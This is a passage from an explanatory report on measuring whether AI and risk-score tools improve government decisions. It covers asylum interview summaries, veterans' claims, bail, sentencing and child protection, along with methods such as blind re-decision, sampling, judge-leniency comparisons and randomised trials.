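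A rise in the number of reviews or appeals doesn't by itself show that decisions have become less accurate. *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes* (Katz, 2026) reports that the number of pending higher-level reviews, in which VA takes a second look at a claim, had doubled since January 2025. One veteran's denial letter mentioned medical problems he didn't have, which he attributed to text copied from someone else's case. The doubling could reflect more errors, but an agency that decides more claims will also receive more requests for review, and the number pending also grows when reviewers are slow. Devlin said that the total number of appeals had increased while the rate had stayed at about 11%.

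### Asylum summaries in the Home Office

The UK Home Office, which decides asylum claims, measured time in minutes when it tested two AI tools. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes the trials. One tool uses a large language model to summarise asylum interviews, whose transcripts can exceed 50 pages. The other searches the department's reports on conditions in different countries and summarises what it finds.

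| | Interview summaries | Country-information search |
|---|---|---|
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Users interviewed afterwards | 11 | 10 |

The 23 minutes was a 32% saving, so reviewing a transcript took about 49 minutes with a summary and 72 without one. Staff logged the times themselves, so the figures are approximate. A saving of this size would still be valuable, since 23 minutes on each of the 90,686 waiting cases comes to roughly 35,000 hours of work.

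But in the trial, technical specialists read every summary first and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The 23 minutes saved for decision-makers doesn't include the specialists' time, which would reduce the overall saving if the department kept the checks. Without the checks, about one in eleven of the summaries reaching decision-makers would be inaccurate or incomplete.

The summaries also had no references to the transcript, because the designers wanted to keep the trial simple. Some users said this was why they saved little time. Without references, a decision-maker who doubts a sentence has to search the transcript for its source, so the people who check most carefully will save the least time.

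The Home Office tried to measure the quality of decisions by having reviewers check a sample from each group using its normal quality-assurance system. They upheld a similar proportion in both. The evaluation concludes that the tools didn't affect quality, but it doesn't give the size of the samples. Even if reviewers had checked every logged case in the summary trial and upheld about 85% in each group, the margin of error on the difference would have been about eight percentage points, so a serious decline could have gone unnoticed.

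The evidence on over-reliance is weaker still, because it comes from interviews. No one interviewed about the summary tool felt it had influenced their decisions. People are often unaware of such influence, and these users had seen only summaries that specialists had already approved.

The department considers both tools to be aids that can't replace any part of the decision. A legal opinion reported by EIN, an immigration-law information service, objects that the tools write new text for the decision-maker rather than simply indexing the sources. This fairly describes how they save reading as well as searching, and it means that an omission from that text can affect a decision even if the official makes it independently. All asylum decision-makers had access to the search tool by November 2025, according to a minister's written answer (Norris, 2025, *Asylum*). A 2026 answer in Parallel Parliament's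 *Asylum* states that the department had not yet put the summary tool into operational use.

### Better ways to time a decision

To learn how officials spend their time, an agency has to record how long they actively work on each case and which documents they open. It can then separate the cases in which they agreed with the tool from those in which they overrode it.

If officials take a median of three minutes to agree with a tool and thirty to override it, they may be deferring to it, but overrides also tend to involve harder cases and may require a written justification. A fairer comparison would use cases of similar length and difficulty and count only the time before the official starts writing. The trend is useful too. If agreements took fifteen minutes when the tool was new and take three a year later, officials have either become much quicker at checking or stopped checking.

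Time should also be compared with the length of the file. In this invented example, two officials each handle equal numbers of short, medium and long files:

| Length of file | Before the tool | Official A with the tool | Official B with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 pages | 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 200 pages | 60 minutes | 20 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 800 pages | 150 minutes | 60 minutes | 30 minutes |
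| **Average** | **80 minutes** | **30 minutes** | **30 minutes** |

A and B have the same average time per case, but A still spends longer when there is more evidence, while B spends the same time on every case and may be reading only the summary. This doesn't prove that B's work is poor, since a long file can be mostly duplicates. The record of which documents B opened would help to show whether B is reading enough. If B never opens the medical records in the 800-page files, a supervisor should check some of those decisions.

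Very fast work should be checked separately. After the Philadelphia case, VA began flagging unusually high output for extra quality review, according to Devlin. This should catch someone who approves hundreds of decisions a day, but not a whole office that gradually speeds up, unless VA also compares current times with past ones.

Finally, the agency should subtract the time it spends on putting errors right:

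Total time per case = time for the first decision + share of cases reworked × time to rework one

Suppose a tool cuts the first decision from 120 minutes to 90, but the share of cases that need rework rises from 10% to 20%, and each of those takes 300 minutes to correct. The average total per case was 120 + 30 = 150 minutes before the tool and is 90 + 60 = 150 minutes with it. The agency has saved no time, although its dashboard shows first decisions taking 25% less time. The calculation should also include the time staff spend on corrections before the first decision. Thomas told lawmakers that employees can spend so long fixing an AI tool's mistakes that their job gets harder, U.S. Medicine reported, and recommended a pilot to find out whether this happens.

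For the claimant, the equivalent measure is the number of days from the claim to the last decision on it. John Cordle, a Navy veteran, filed a disability claim in 2022 and received three denials before the Board of Veterans' Appeals approved it in late 2025. Faster denials would have improved VA's average decision time without necessarily getting him the right answer sooner. The number of days to the last decision can also mislead when a veteran gives up after a wrong denial, because that denial then counts as the last decision.

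## How to establish which decisions were correct

If an agency wrongly denies a veteran's claim and the veteran gives up, the mistake won't show up in the agency's appeal figures or processing times. Finding it requires checking the decision against independent evidence. For risk decisions, that means addressing the selective labels problem, since nobody can observe what people in jail would have done if released. For entitlement decisions, it means asking experts to decide the same file again, and they don't always agree with one another.

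### Defendants whose outcomes are missing

Suppose judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants and jail the other 300. Of those released, 105 (15%) reoffend, but nobody knows how many of those jailed would have. The judges made between 105 mistakes, if all 300 would have reoffended, and 405, if none would have.

A tool is just as hard to score. Suppose it would also have released 700 people: 600 of those the judges released, of whom 80 reoffended, and 100 of those the judges detained. Between 80 and 180 of the tool's 700 would have reoffended, compared with 105 of the judges' 700. The tool would have done better than the judges if fewer than 25 of the 100 detainees would have reoffended, but court records alone can't show how many would have.

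Estimates that assume the detainees would have behaved like released people with the same scores can be wrong, because a judge may have detained someone for a reason that the tool doesn't record, such as a threat he made in the courtroom. Suppose 20% of those released people reoffended. The estimate for the 100 detainees is then 20, and the tool appears to do better than the judges. But if the true rate among the 100 was 30%, the tool did worse. The study of sentencing in Virginia relied on this assumption, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat its results as more tentative for that reason.

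### What lenient judges reveal about strict ones

A better method is possible when a court assigns cases to judges at random, because each judge then gets a similar mix of defendants. Suppose the figures above are for a strict judge, who released 700 of her 1,000 defendants. Suppose also that a lenient colleague released 900 of his 1,000, and 162 of those released (18%) reoffended.

His results help to estimate how many of the people she detained would have reoffended. If he had released everyone, between 162 and 262 people would have reoffended, depending on what the 100 he detained would have done. Her defendants were similar, so the same range applies to them. Of the people she released, 105 reoffended, so between 57 and 157 of the 300 she detained would have reoffended if released.

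An analyst can get a single estimate by extrapolating, as Angelova and colleagues did with many judges. The lenient judge's release rate is 20 percentage points higher than the strict judge's, and the reoffending rate is 3 points higher. Extending that trend in a straight line to a judge who releases everyone gives an estimated reoffending rate of 19.5%, or 195 people, including 90 of the strict judge's detainees.

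| Method | How many of the 300 detainees would have reoffended | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0–300 | Nothing |
| Copy the rate among people she released | 45 | Her detainees were no riskier than the people she released |
| Compare with the lenient judge | 57–157 | Both judges received similar defendants |
| Extend the trend to a 100% release rate | 90 | Both judges received similar defendants, and the trend is a straight line |

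The copied rate falls outside the range from the lenient judge, so the shortcut gives the wrong answer in this example. The extrapolated figure is plausible, but it depends on the shape of the line, and the people whom even lenient judges detain may be far riskier than the trend suggests. An agency should publish the range along with the single estimate.

The lenient judge's cases also allow a direct test of the tool. An analyst takes the 900 people he released and removes the 200 the tool scored highest. That leaves 700, the same number the strict judge released, and all their outcomes are known. If 90 of them reoffended, the tool chose better than the strict judge, because 105 of the people he released reoffended. However, the lenient judge had already detained 100 people, perhaps wisely, so this tests the tool in combination with him and can't test a tool that would release anyone he detained.

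This method fails if cases aren't assigned at random. If the lenient judge sits on mornings when most of the charges are minor, his defendants are a poor guide to other judges' defendants. The ranges in the table should also be somewhat wider to allow for chance, because with 900 released defendants, his 18% has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. An agency can't use the method if one official decides everything or if supervisors give the hardest cases to the most experienced staff.

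### Bail judges in New York City

Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used differences in leniency among New York City's bail judges to compare the judges' decisions with those of a machine-learning tool the researchers had built. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges detained, they tried several assumptions about what would have happened if they had been released. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that, in the simulations, the tool could have reduced crime (mostly missed court appearances) by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime.

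The judges had trouble with the riskiest defendants, releasing those with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. Stricter judges detained more people from all parts of the risk range, not just the next-riskiest. Judges seem to have given too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people who faced minor charges and to treat low-risk people as dangerous if the charge was serious.

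The researchers also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions. It did better than the judges, probably because it applied their usual approach consistently, while they varied from case to case.

These gains assume that the tool makes the decisions. A tool that only advises judges may achieve much less, as the trial in Dane County suggests. The comparison also assumes that the judges had the same priorities and equally good private information about defendants. If they didn't, differences in values or information may explain some of the apparent mistakes.

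Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, examined the same city's judges one at a time and made weaker assumptions. His test looks for decisions that no consistent risk threshold could explain. Suppose a judge releases a group of people with long records of missed hearings, and 40% of them miss court again. Her threshold, the highest risk she will accept, must be at least 40%. Suppose she also detains some people with clean records, and a comparison with lenient colleagues shows that at most 25% of them would have missed court. Detaining them makes sense only if her threshold is 25% or lower. No single threshold fits both sets of decisions, regardless of how much she values liberty or what she learned in the courtroom.

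She could still defend these decisions if she thought a long record mattered for some reason other than risk. The test therefore needs an assumption about which characteristics a judge may care about for their own sake. Rambachan, for example, allowed that judges might treat people differently because of race, so he compared only people of the same race. He proves that without such an assumption, or without some limit on what detainees might have done, every pattern of decisions is defensible.

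At least 20% of judges failed the test, according to Rambachan's 2022 working paper, which covers decisions from 2008 to 2013. Because this is a minimum, it doesn't show that the other 80% decided correctly. The judges who failed responded too little to the difference between clearly low-risk and clearly high-risk people.

Rambachan then simulated two ways of using an algorithm. In the first, the algorithm replaced these judges only for defendants with the highest or lowest predicted risk. On a measure that combines missed court dates with the number of people detained, the results were never worse than the judges' own and were up to 20% better. In the second, the algorithm made every decision. The results then depended on how much weight detention and missed court dates received, and in some versions they were up to 25% worse. Evidence that judges make certain mistakes therefore does not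 by itself justify handing all their decisions to a tool.

### Arrests are not crimes, and risk is not the only aim

All these methods depend on an accurate record of what released people did. Rearrest records are particularly poor because they also reflect what the police did. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 people released in each of two districts commit a crime. Police arrest 60% of these offenders in one district and 30% in the other, so the records show reoffending rates of 12% and 6%. A tool that learns from these records will rate people in the first district as twice as risky. If researchers then check its predictions against later arrests, the tool will look accurate because those arrests are distorted in the same way as the training data.

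Dyevre and Shahvaroughi have more confidence in studies that use missed court dates or breaches of parole conditions, which depend less on police resources than arrests do. If an agency also cares about crime, it should count arrests for serious violence, such as attempted murder, separately from arrests for minor offences, such as shoplifting. It can then check whether its conclusions hold for both.

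Even perfect data on crime would not show whether every decision was right. The law usually lets a sentencing judge consider what punishment the crime deserves and whether punishing it will deter others. A judge who imprisons a low-risk person for a grave crime may therefore have assessed his risk correctly. Kleinberg and colleagues chose to study bail partly to avoid this problem, since the law required the judges in their sample to consider only risk. Even in bail cases, outcome data can show that a judge detains the wrong people but not that she detains too many, because that depends on how much risk justifies jail.

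### Deciding a claim again without seeing the first answer

The most direct check on an entitlement decision is a blind re-decision, in which an expert decides the claim again without seeing the tool's recommendation or the original decision.

The experts should be qualified to make the same decision, preferably work in another office, and gain nothing from a high or low error rate. They also need more time than the original official had, because an expert given the same forty minutes as a claims processor may miss the same page.

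To hide the recommendation, the agency has to remove traces of the tool's work throughout the file, including any summary it wrote, its tags on the evidence and its draft letter. The agency should also hide the original official's name and whether the person appealed. The expert should see all the original documents available on the day of the decision and nothing later, because later evidence could make a reasonable decision look wrong.

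A second decision on the same file can't reveal evidence that nobody collected. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, has a legal duty to help veterans obtain records that support their claims. If it never asked for a hospital's records, two careful people could both wrongly reject the claim. Experts should therefore be able to answer that the file is too incomplete to decide, and the agency should count those cases separately.

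### When the experts disagree

Experts make mistakes too, which limits how accurately an agency can use their judgments to measure officials' errors. Suppose officials decide 90% of yes-or-no claims correctly, an expert decides 95% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in 14% of cases, made up of 9.5% in which only the official is wrong and 4.5% in which only the expert is. An agency that counted every disagreement as an official's error would report an error rate of 14% when the true figure is 10%. If the officials made no mistakes at all, it would still report an error rate of 5%.

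*Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes wide, long-standing differences in how judges at the US Social Security Administration decide disability appeals. The people who review those judges' decisions also vary. The economist Mullainathan notes that even a single judge treats cases differently from day to day. An agency can measure this inconsistency by giving an expert the same file twice, some months apart, without saying so.

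The usual remedy is to have two experts decide each file separately. With the figures above, they would disagree in 9.5% of cases and both be wrong in only about one in 400, provided their mistakes are unrelated. If a training course taught them both the same misreading of a rule, they will agree on wrong decisions.

A third expert, or a small panel, then reviews the cases where the two experts disagree. This reviewer should see both experts' reasons but still not the original decision or the AI's recommendation. Suppose an agency checks 400 claims. In 342 both experts reach the same answer as the official, in 28 they agree that the official was wrong, and in 30 they disagree with each other. A panel reviews those 30 and finds that the official was wrong in 12 and right in 12. The other 6 depend on a rule that people can reasonably read in two ways. The agency should report 40 errors and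 6 open cases, and ask its lawyers to clarify the rule.

A more precise standard also reduces disagreement. Staff at Social Security's Appeals Council, the last level of appeal inside the agency, used to give it free-form analyses. The Council then defined a good decision as one that is factually accurate, procedurally adequate, supported by the record and consistent with policy. Its members mapped the rules onto a decision tree with about 2,000 possible types of decision and built the tree into the software staff used for their analysis. When the agency later looked at individual judges' work, it found that nearly all their errors were inadvertent. Judges had developed shortcuts that occasionally gave the wrong result.

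### How many files to check

Forty errors in 400 cases is an error rate of 10%, but another random sample of 400 would give a slightly different figure. The margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level is:

1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 400) = 0.029, or about 3 percentage points

The true rate is therefore probably between 7% and 13%. If the agency made 50,000 such decisions in a year, about 5,000 were wrong, with a plausible range of 3,500 to 6,500.

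The number of decisions an agency makes has little effect on how many it needs to sample. A sample of 400 is almost as informative about 500,000 decisions as about 50,000, provided that every decision has the same chance of selection. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many files. The main difficulty is measuring error rates in small groups. If the 400 files come equally from ten offices, each office has only 40, and the margin of error for an office with a 10% error rate is about 9 percentage points, so the agency can't use that sample to rank its offices.

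### Why overrides need a larger sample

A random sample will also contain few overrides if officials nearly always follow the tool. At an agreement rate of 98%, a sample of 400 decisions will contain about eight overrides, too few to learn much from. The agency should sample overrides separately from decisions that followed the recommendation.

Suppose an agency made 20,000 yes-or-no decisions, following its AI tool in 19,600 and overriding it in 400. Experts re-decide 300 of the first group and 100 of the second.

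| | All decisions | Files checked | Errors found | Estimated errors in all decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the recommendation | 19,600 | 300 | 24 (8%) | 1,568 |
| Overrode the recommendation | 400 | 100 | 40 (40%) | 160 |
| **Total** | **20,000** | **400** | **64** | **1,728 (8.6%)** |

The raw sample's 16% error rate is misleading for the same reason as in the audit of veterans' overrides, so the last column weights each group by its real size.

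These figures also show how often officials catch the tool's mistakes. Officials accepted 1,568 wrong recommendations and correctly overrode another 240, so they caught about 13% of the tool's roughly 1,808 mistakes. They also overrode 160 correct recommendations, so their 400 overrides raised accuracy from about 91.0% to 91.4%. The 13% is uncertain because it rests on 24 errors found in 300 files. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 20%, but any figure in that range would mean officials miss most of the tool's mistakes.

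The agency can take extra files from any group it is concerned about, such as denials to people without a lawyer, as long as it keeps a random sample of everything else. The Administrative Conference of the United States is a federal agency that advises others on procedure. Its *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* advises agencies to consider combining random sampling with targeted review and peer review, and to check periodically whether the quality system itself works.

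### An accuracy programme that did not reduce errors

Few agencies have done that last check, but researchers did it for the US Board of Veterans' Appeals. The Board hears cases from veterans who dispute a decision on their benefits. A veteran who loses there can appeal to the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims, which may remand the case, meaning send it back to the Board for another decision.

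The Board set up a quality review programme in 1998. A computer picked draft decisions at random, about 5% of them in most accounts, and a team of highly regarded staff attorneys read each one before the Board issued it. If they found a legal error, they wrote a memorandum to the judge, who could correct the draft. The programme's official aims were to measure accuracy and to reduce the number of decisions that the court sent back.

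Cases were selected for review at random, which made the second aim easy to test. The reviewed and unreviewed cases were alike except for the review, so if it removed errors, the court should have sent back fewer of the reviewed cases. *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) compared nearly 600,000 cases from 2002 to 2016 and found that the programme had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals. The estimates were precise enough to rule out a sizeable benefit.

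During this time, the Board told Congress and the public that its decisions were 91–95% accurate. When veterans appealed decisions that the reviewers had passed as free of errors, the court sent back nearly three-quarters of them, according to *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, an article from SIEPR, the Stanford institute where Ho is a senior fellow.

That figure covers only appealed decisions, so it isn't the Board's error rate. The court also often remands a case because the Board explained its decision badly, and the veteran may lose again. The comparison of reviewed and unreviewed cases is stronger evidence, because veterans' choices about whether to appeal and the court's strictness about explanations should have affected both groups equally.

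If judges learned from the memoranda and applied the lessons to all their cases, both groups would have improved and the comparison would have missed that benefit. But the court was still sending back about 80% of appealed decisions years later, so there is little sign of a general improvement.

Ho and colleagues conclude that the programme probably failed by design. The reviewers' findings determined the accuracy rate, which the Board used to show Congress that it was doing well. Each additional error they found would have helped a veteran and lowered the score. The Board dealt with this by counting errors very leniently. David Ames, who once ran the review office and later co-wrote the study, said the attorneys were producing "an essentially arbitrary number that glossed over quality problems". In a companion article, *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues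 argue that the programme served to reassure Congress with an appearance of accuracy.

The Board still had many of the same problems in 2023, when GAO examined the system. Reviewers counted only "undebatable" errors, out of respect for the judges' discretion. A judge heard about an error only if the team's chief and a majority of the team agreed on it, and the judge could then ignore the advice. The Board didn't record whether anyone corrected the draft. One official calculated the accuracy rate, and nobody checked the work. The Board had also lost the original data for two of the four years GAO asked about.

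In fiscal year 2022, reviewers found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts under the Board's newer appeals process, an error rate of 8.1%. The sample was large enough to keep the margin of error to little more than one percentage point. The Board reported 91.9% accuracy, just short of its 92% target. But this figure counted only undebatable mistakes, and avoiding those is a much lower standard than making the right decision.

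An agency can avoid this by giving the two jobs to separate teams. One should re-decide a random sample blind and report the results to someone outside the department it is measuring. The other should find and correct errors, without its findings lowering anyone's score. GAO also recommended that the Board study whether its judges decide similar cases consistently. The Board disagreed with that recommendation but accepted the other three. It has since told GAO that it is building a database of the decisions the court sends back, including the specific law behind each remand, and planning monthly reports for its judges.

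### Software that checks draft decisions

Social Security built software called Insight to find errors in disability appeal decisions before they reach the claimant. It checks a draft decision for roughly 30 kinds of possible mistake and alerts the official to any it finds. All staff at the appeals level have had access since late 2017, and all staff at the hearings level since late 2018.

Disability decisions follow five steps in a fixed order, which include checking whether the claimant is working and whether she could still do her old job. Insight, as Glaze and colleagues describe it, finds the draft's conclusion for each step and compares it with the agency's rules and case records. If a draft relies on a rule for older workers, for example, Insight can look up the claimant's date of birth and warn the official if the rule doesn't apply. It doesn't decide any part of the claim or propose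 a correction, and staff see an on-screen reminder to treat each warning as a starting point for their own analysis.

An agency that can afford experts for only a small sample could run every draft through a check like Insight, as Ho, Marcus and Ray point out in The Regulatory Review. But Insight mainly catches drafts that contradict themselves, the records or the rules. A judge who gives too little weight to a doctor's report can still reach the wrong result in a consistent decision that states the correct age and cites the right regulation.

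The evidence that Insight improves decisions is encouraging but thin. Most of the volunteers surveyed in an early trial said its warnings were accurate and easy to understand, and the agency found that it didn't slow their work. Later internal studies linked it to better drafts and more efficient processing. Glaze and colleagues acknowledge that formal evaluations of its effect on accuracy and remands have been limited. One of those colleagues, Gerald Ray, used to help run the office that developed Insight.

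The evidence can also be circular. Hearings staff use Insight to correct their drafts, and appeals staff use it to look for problems in the resulting decisions. If appeals staff then find fewer problems, the decisions may have improved, or they may just contain fewer of the 30 issues that Insight flags. Having experts decide the same cases again, blind and without Insight, would show which explanation is right.

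In another project, Social Security did keep a tool's output from its decision-makers, to avoid prejudicing their decisions. The tool was a model that estimated which pending appeals were likely to succeed, so that staff could deal with them sooner. The decision-makers' rulings therefore provided an independent check on the model, which had greatly overestimated the number of awards. It marked 10% of cases as likely awards, but the average rate of fully favourable decisions was only 2.5–3%.

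## Comparing decisions made with and without the tool

If experts re-decide a sample of an agency's cases and find that 10% of the decisions were wrong, the agency still doesn't know whether its tool is helping, because officials working without it might have decided 14% of the same cases wrongly, or only 7%.

Comparing decisions with those from the year before the tool was introduced is unreliable because other things change too, as the court rules did in Dane County. It is better to compare similar cases from the same period, some decided with the tool and some without. The best method is to choose at random which cases come with a recommendation for the official. Without random assignment, an accident such as a software limit may have divided the cases almost as fairly.

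### The Dane County trial

In Dane County, the court commissioner received the Public Safety Assessment's printout for even-numbered cases and decided odd-numbered cases without it (Raji and Liu, 2025, *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*). Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. They treated each decision as a choice between cash bail and a signature bond, and their main outcome was an arrest for a new crime.

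Because of the selective labels problem, nobody can calculate either group's error rate, but randomisation still reveals the difference between the two rates. In this invented example, each group has 1,000 people, and "released" means that the judge didn't require cash:

| | Tool hidden | Tool shown | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released and rearrested | 140 | 130 | −10 |
| Released and not rearrested | 560 | 550 | −10 |
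| Given cash bail | 300 | 320 | +20 |

The first row counts false negatives, which fell by 10. False positives are people who got cash bail but would have stayed out of trouble if released. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, both groups should contain about the same number who would stay out of trouble if released. If that number is 750, the judge gave needless cash bail to 190 people without the tool (750 − 560) and 200 with it (750 − 550). If it is 800, the figures are 240 and 250. False positives rise by 10 either way, so the total number of errors stays the same.

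The method assumes that the printout affects people only through the judge's decision. It would fail if, for example, someone who heard in court that he was "high risk" behaved differently as a result.

In the real trial, seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points. It did not significantly change the total number of errors or either type of error, overall or for any racial or gender group. The judge also did not become noticeably better at choosing which recommendations to override.

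The tool may still have had an effect. If it never led the judge to decide against its recommendation, it changed only about 5.6% of decisions. Even if 60% of those changes corrected mistakes and 40% introduced new ones, the error rate would have fallen by only about one percentage point. With 1,891 cases, a simple comparison of total errors has a margin of error of roughly seven points, so it would not have detected an improvement that small.

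### Would the tool have done better alone?

The trial had no group in which the tool made the decisions, but cases where the tool and the judge disagreed give some idea of how it would have done. When the tool recommended cash bail and the judge released the person anyway, the outcome is on record, and if the person stayed out of trouble, the tool's recommendation was a false positive. When the tool recommended release and the judge set cash bail, the outcome is missing, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated a range covering every possibility. In most disagreements the tool recommended cash bail and the judge released the person, so most outcomes were known and the range was narrow enough to be useful.

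The tool alone would have produced more false positives (needless cash bail) than the judge, but there was generally no significant difference in false negatives (releases that led to a new arrest). The judge was clearly better when one false positive counted 1.78 to 100 times as much as one false negative. At lower weightings, down to the minimum tested of one-hundredth, the evidence was inconclusive about which was better.

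The researchers also asked Llama 3, a large language model released in 2024, to make the same decisions from the factors that the Public Safety Assessment uses. It also produced more false positives than the judge. This is weak evidence about current models, which are far more capable, and about any model that can read the whole file. The researchers have published their data, and their method needs only a recommendation for each case. Anyone could therefore test a newer model on the same arrests without running another trial.

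### The same tool in Utah

A larger trial shows how much the result depends on the judges. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) analysed 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties, where chance decided whether judges received the Public Safety Assessment. These judges made the first bail decision online, without a hearing. They had the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer and any criminal records they chose to look up.

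Utah's judges were much harsher than the tool. It recommended release without cash bail in about two-thirds of cases, but judges who couldn't see it released only 18% of people. Showing it raised agreement from about 42% to 48%, much the same increase as in Dane County. The published counts are enough for a rough version of the Dane County calculation:

| Per 1,000 cases | Tool hidden | Tool shown | Change |
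|---|---|---|---|
| Released and rearrested within two years | 22 | 30 | +8 |
| Released and not rearrested | 161 | 206 | +45 |
| Not released without cash bail | 817 | 764 | −53 |

Judges who saw the tool made about 45 fewer needless demands for cash bail or detention per 1,000 cases, and about 8 more releases that led to a new arrest. The margins of error are about 15 and 6, so chance is unlikely to explain either change. Showing judges the tool was an improvement unless one of those rearrests is more than about five times as bad as one needless demand.

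But the tool may not have helped judges pick the right people to release. About 15% of the additional people they released were rearrested, close to the 16% for everyone in the group without the tool. Judges might have done about as well by releasing more people at random. The estimate is too imprecise to settle this, but an agency should check whether its tool improves officials' judgment or only makes them more lenient.

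Imai and colleagues also question what counts as an error. A risk score estimates what will happen if a person is released, but not whether cash bail would change it. Some people would be rearrested only if released, and others only if given cash bail, perhaps because they lost a job during a few weeks in jail. Studying both possibilities requires the stronger assumption that the researchers know everything that influenced the judges. That assumption is more plausible in Utah than elsewhere because the researchers obtained the files the judges read. They found that the case for showing judges the tool generally grew stronger as the assumed burden of cash bail increased.

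### Fewer injured children without more agreement

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial in a Colorado county where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random half of families, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years. The trial included 4,681 children and ran for 17 months from November 2020. The researchers linked the children's names to statewide hospital records, so their measure of harm did not depend on the agency's decisions.

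Children whose teams had the score went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit, including those for injuries and exposure to drugs, was also lower for these children.

Yet the teams' decisions did not match the score more closely when they had the tool. They investigated about 30% of reports with or without it, and in both groups, children with high scores were hardly more likely to be investigated than children with low scores. An agency that tracked only agreement with the score would have concluded that the tool had no effect.

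The teams seem to have become better at choosing whom to visit for reasons other than the score. Among children they decided not to investigate, those whose teams had the score later suffered less harm. Investigations could not have caused this difference, so the most likely explanation is that teams with the score were better at recognising which children were safe. Among children they did investigate, the share with injuries rose from 6% to about 11%.

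Notes from the meetings suggest how this happened. Teams with the score more often discussed custody, the other children's situation and what had changed since earlier reports. The score summarised the family's history, which may have left more time to discuss the new allegation. A high score also isn't always a reason for another visit, because within the past year the agency had already investigated 30% of the children with the highest score.

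These results are promising but not conclusive. If the tool made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap in injuries this large about one time in 15, and a gap in the index this large about one time in 22. The number of new reports about the children did not fall significantly. Grimon and Mills also corrected earlier drafts. One draft reported that the link between scores and investigations had weakened slightly, but that result came from 544 children whose cases went to overflow meetings that never used the tool.

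In a second trial, seeing the score did change decisions. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer attention. Supervisors who saw the score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, with little change for other children. Later reports of maltreatment fell, but these are a less independent measure than hospital records, partly because a child in foster care no longer lives with the family that had been reported.

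### A score that appeared only in the morning

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studies child-protection teams in a large county in the western United States. Because of a software limit, the teams could see a risk score in their morning meetings but not in their afternoon ones. The study uses about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023 to compare how decisions in the morning and afternoon meetings changed after the score became available. Anything else that altered the agency's work, such as the pandemic, should have affected both sets of meetings.

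Teams with the score investigated fewer low-risk reports and more often chose a less intrusive kind of investigation. These effects were small and faded over time, and decisions about higher-risk reports did not change.

This design is weaker than a randomised trial, because something besides the score could have changed only in the mornings. But the study covered more than three years, long enough to reveal a decline that a short trial would miss. Vaithianathan also led development of the tool in the Colorado trial, so she has an interest in how such tools perform, which if anything makes the modest result more credible.

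### Sentencing in Virginia and bail in Kentucky

Where a tool has a cutoff, researchers can compare people just above and just below it. Two defendants one point apart are almost equally risky, but only one gets the "low risk" label. If judges treat them very differently, the label is probably the reason. The comparison reveals little about people far from the cutoff, whose scores may have a larger or smaller effect on judges.

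Virginia gave judges risk scores for people convicted of felonies. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, a 2019 working paper by Stevenson and Doleac, found that the scores led judges to give longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter sentences to those with low ones. The published version (2024) found no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration. Judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, which suggests that they had aims besides reducing risk. For example, a judge might show mercy to a 19-year-old even though being young raises the predicted risk of reoffending.

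Kentucky passed a law in 2011 that required judges to consider a risk score when they set bail. In a 2018 study of more than a million cases, Stevenson found that judges changed how they set bail but released only slightly more people, and that they gradually returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose. In a study of the same reform, Albright found that judges were more likely to override lenient recommendations for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants. A tool can therefore widen racial gaps even if it makes the same recommendations for similar people.

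In a policy brief on both states, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) stress that the effects of such tools "depend crucially on how judges use them". An agency can't assume that a tool that produced good results in one court will do so in another.

### Agreement and better outcomes do not go together

Across these places, movement towards the score is a poor guide to whether people were better off:

| Place and decision | Did decisions move towards the tool? | What happened to outcomes |
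|---|---|---|
| Dane County, bail | Agreement rose 5.6 points | No significant change in errors |
| Utah, bail | Agreement rose about 6 points | Many fewer needless demands for bail or detention, slightly more releases followed by a new arrest |
| Colorado, child protection | No visible change | Fewer injuries |
| Northampton County, child protection | Yes, for the highest scores | Fewer later reports |
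| Virginia, sentencing | Yes, but less over time | No detectable gain in safety |

Pooled reviews include more studies, but many are weak. Viljoen and colleagues (2019) combined 22 studies of courts and correctional agencies that had adopted risk assessments. On average, detention and reoffending fell slightly, but neither result remained statistically significant after they removed studies with a high risk of bias. They rated the strength of the evidence as low. A newer review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi calls for research on the conditions under which tools improve judges' decisions. An average across very different courts can't identify those conditions.

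### Scores can change values as well as predictions

Supporters of risk assessments usually assume that a score improves a judge's estimate of the risk without changing how much risk the judge will accept.

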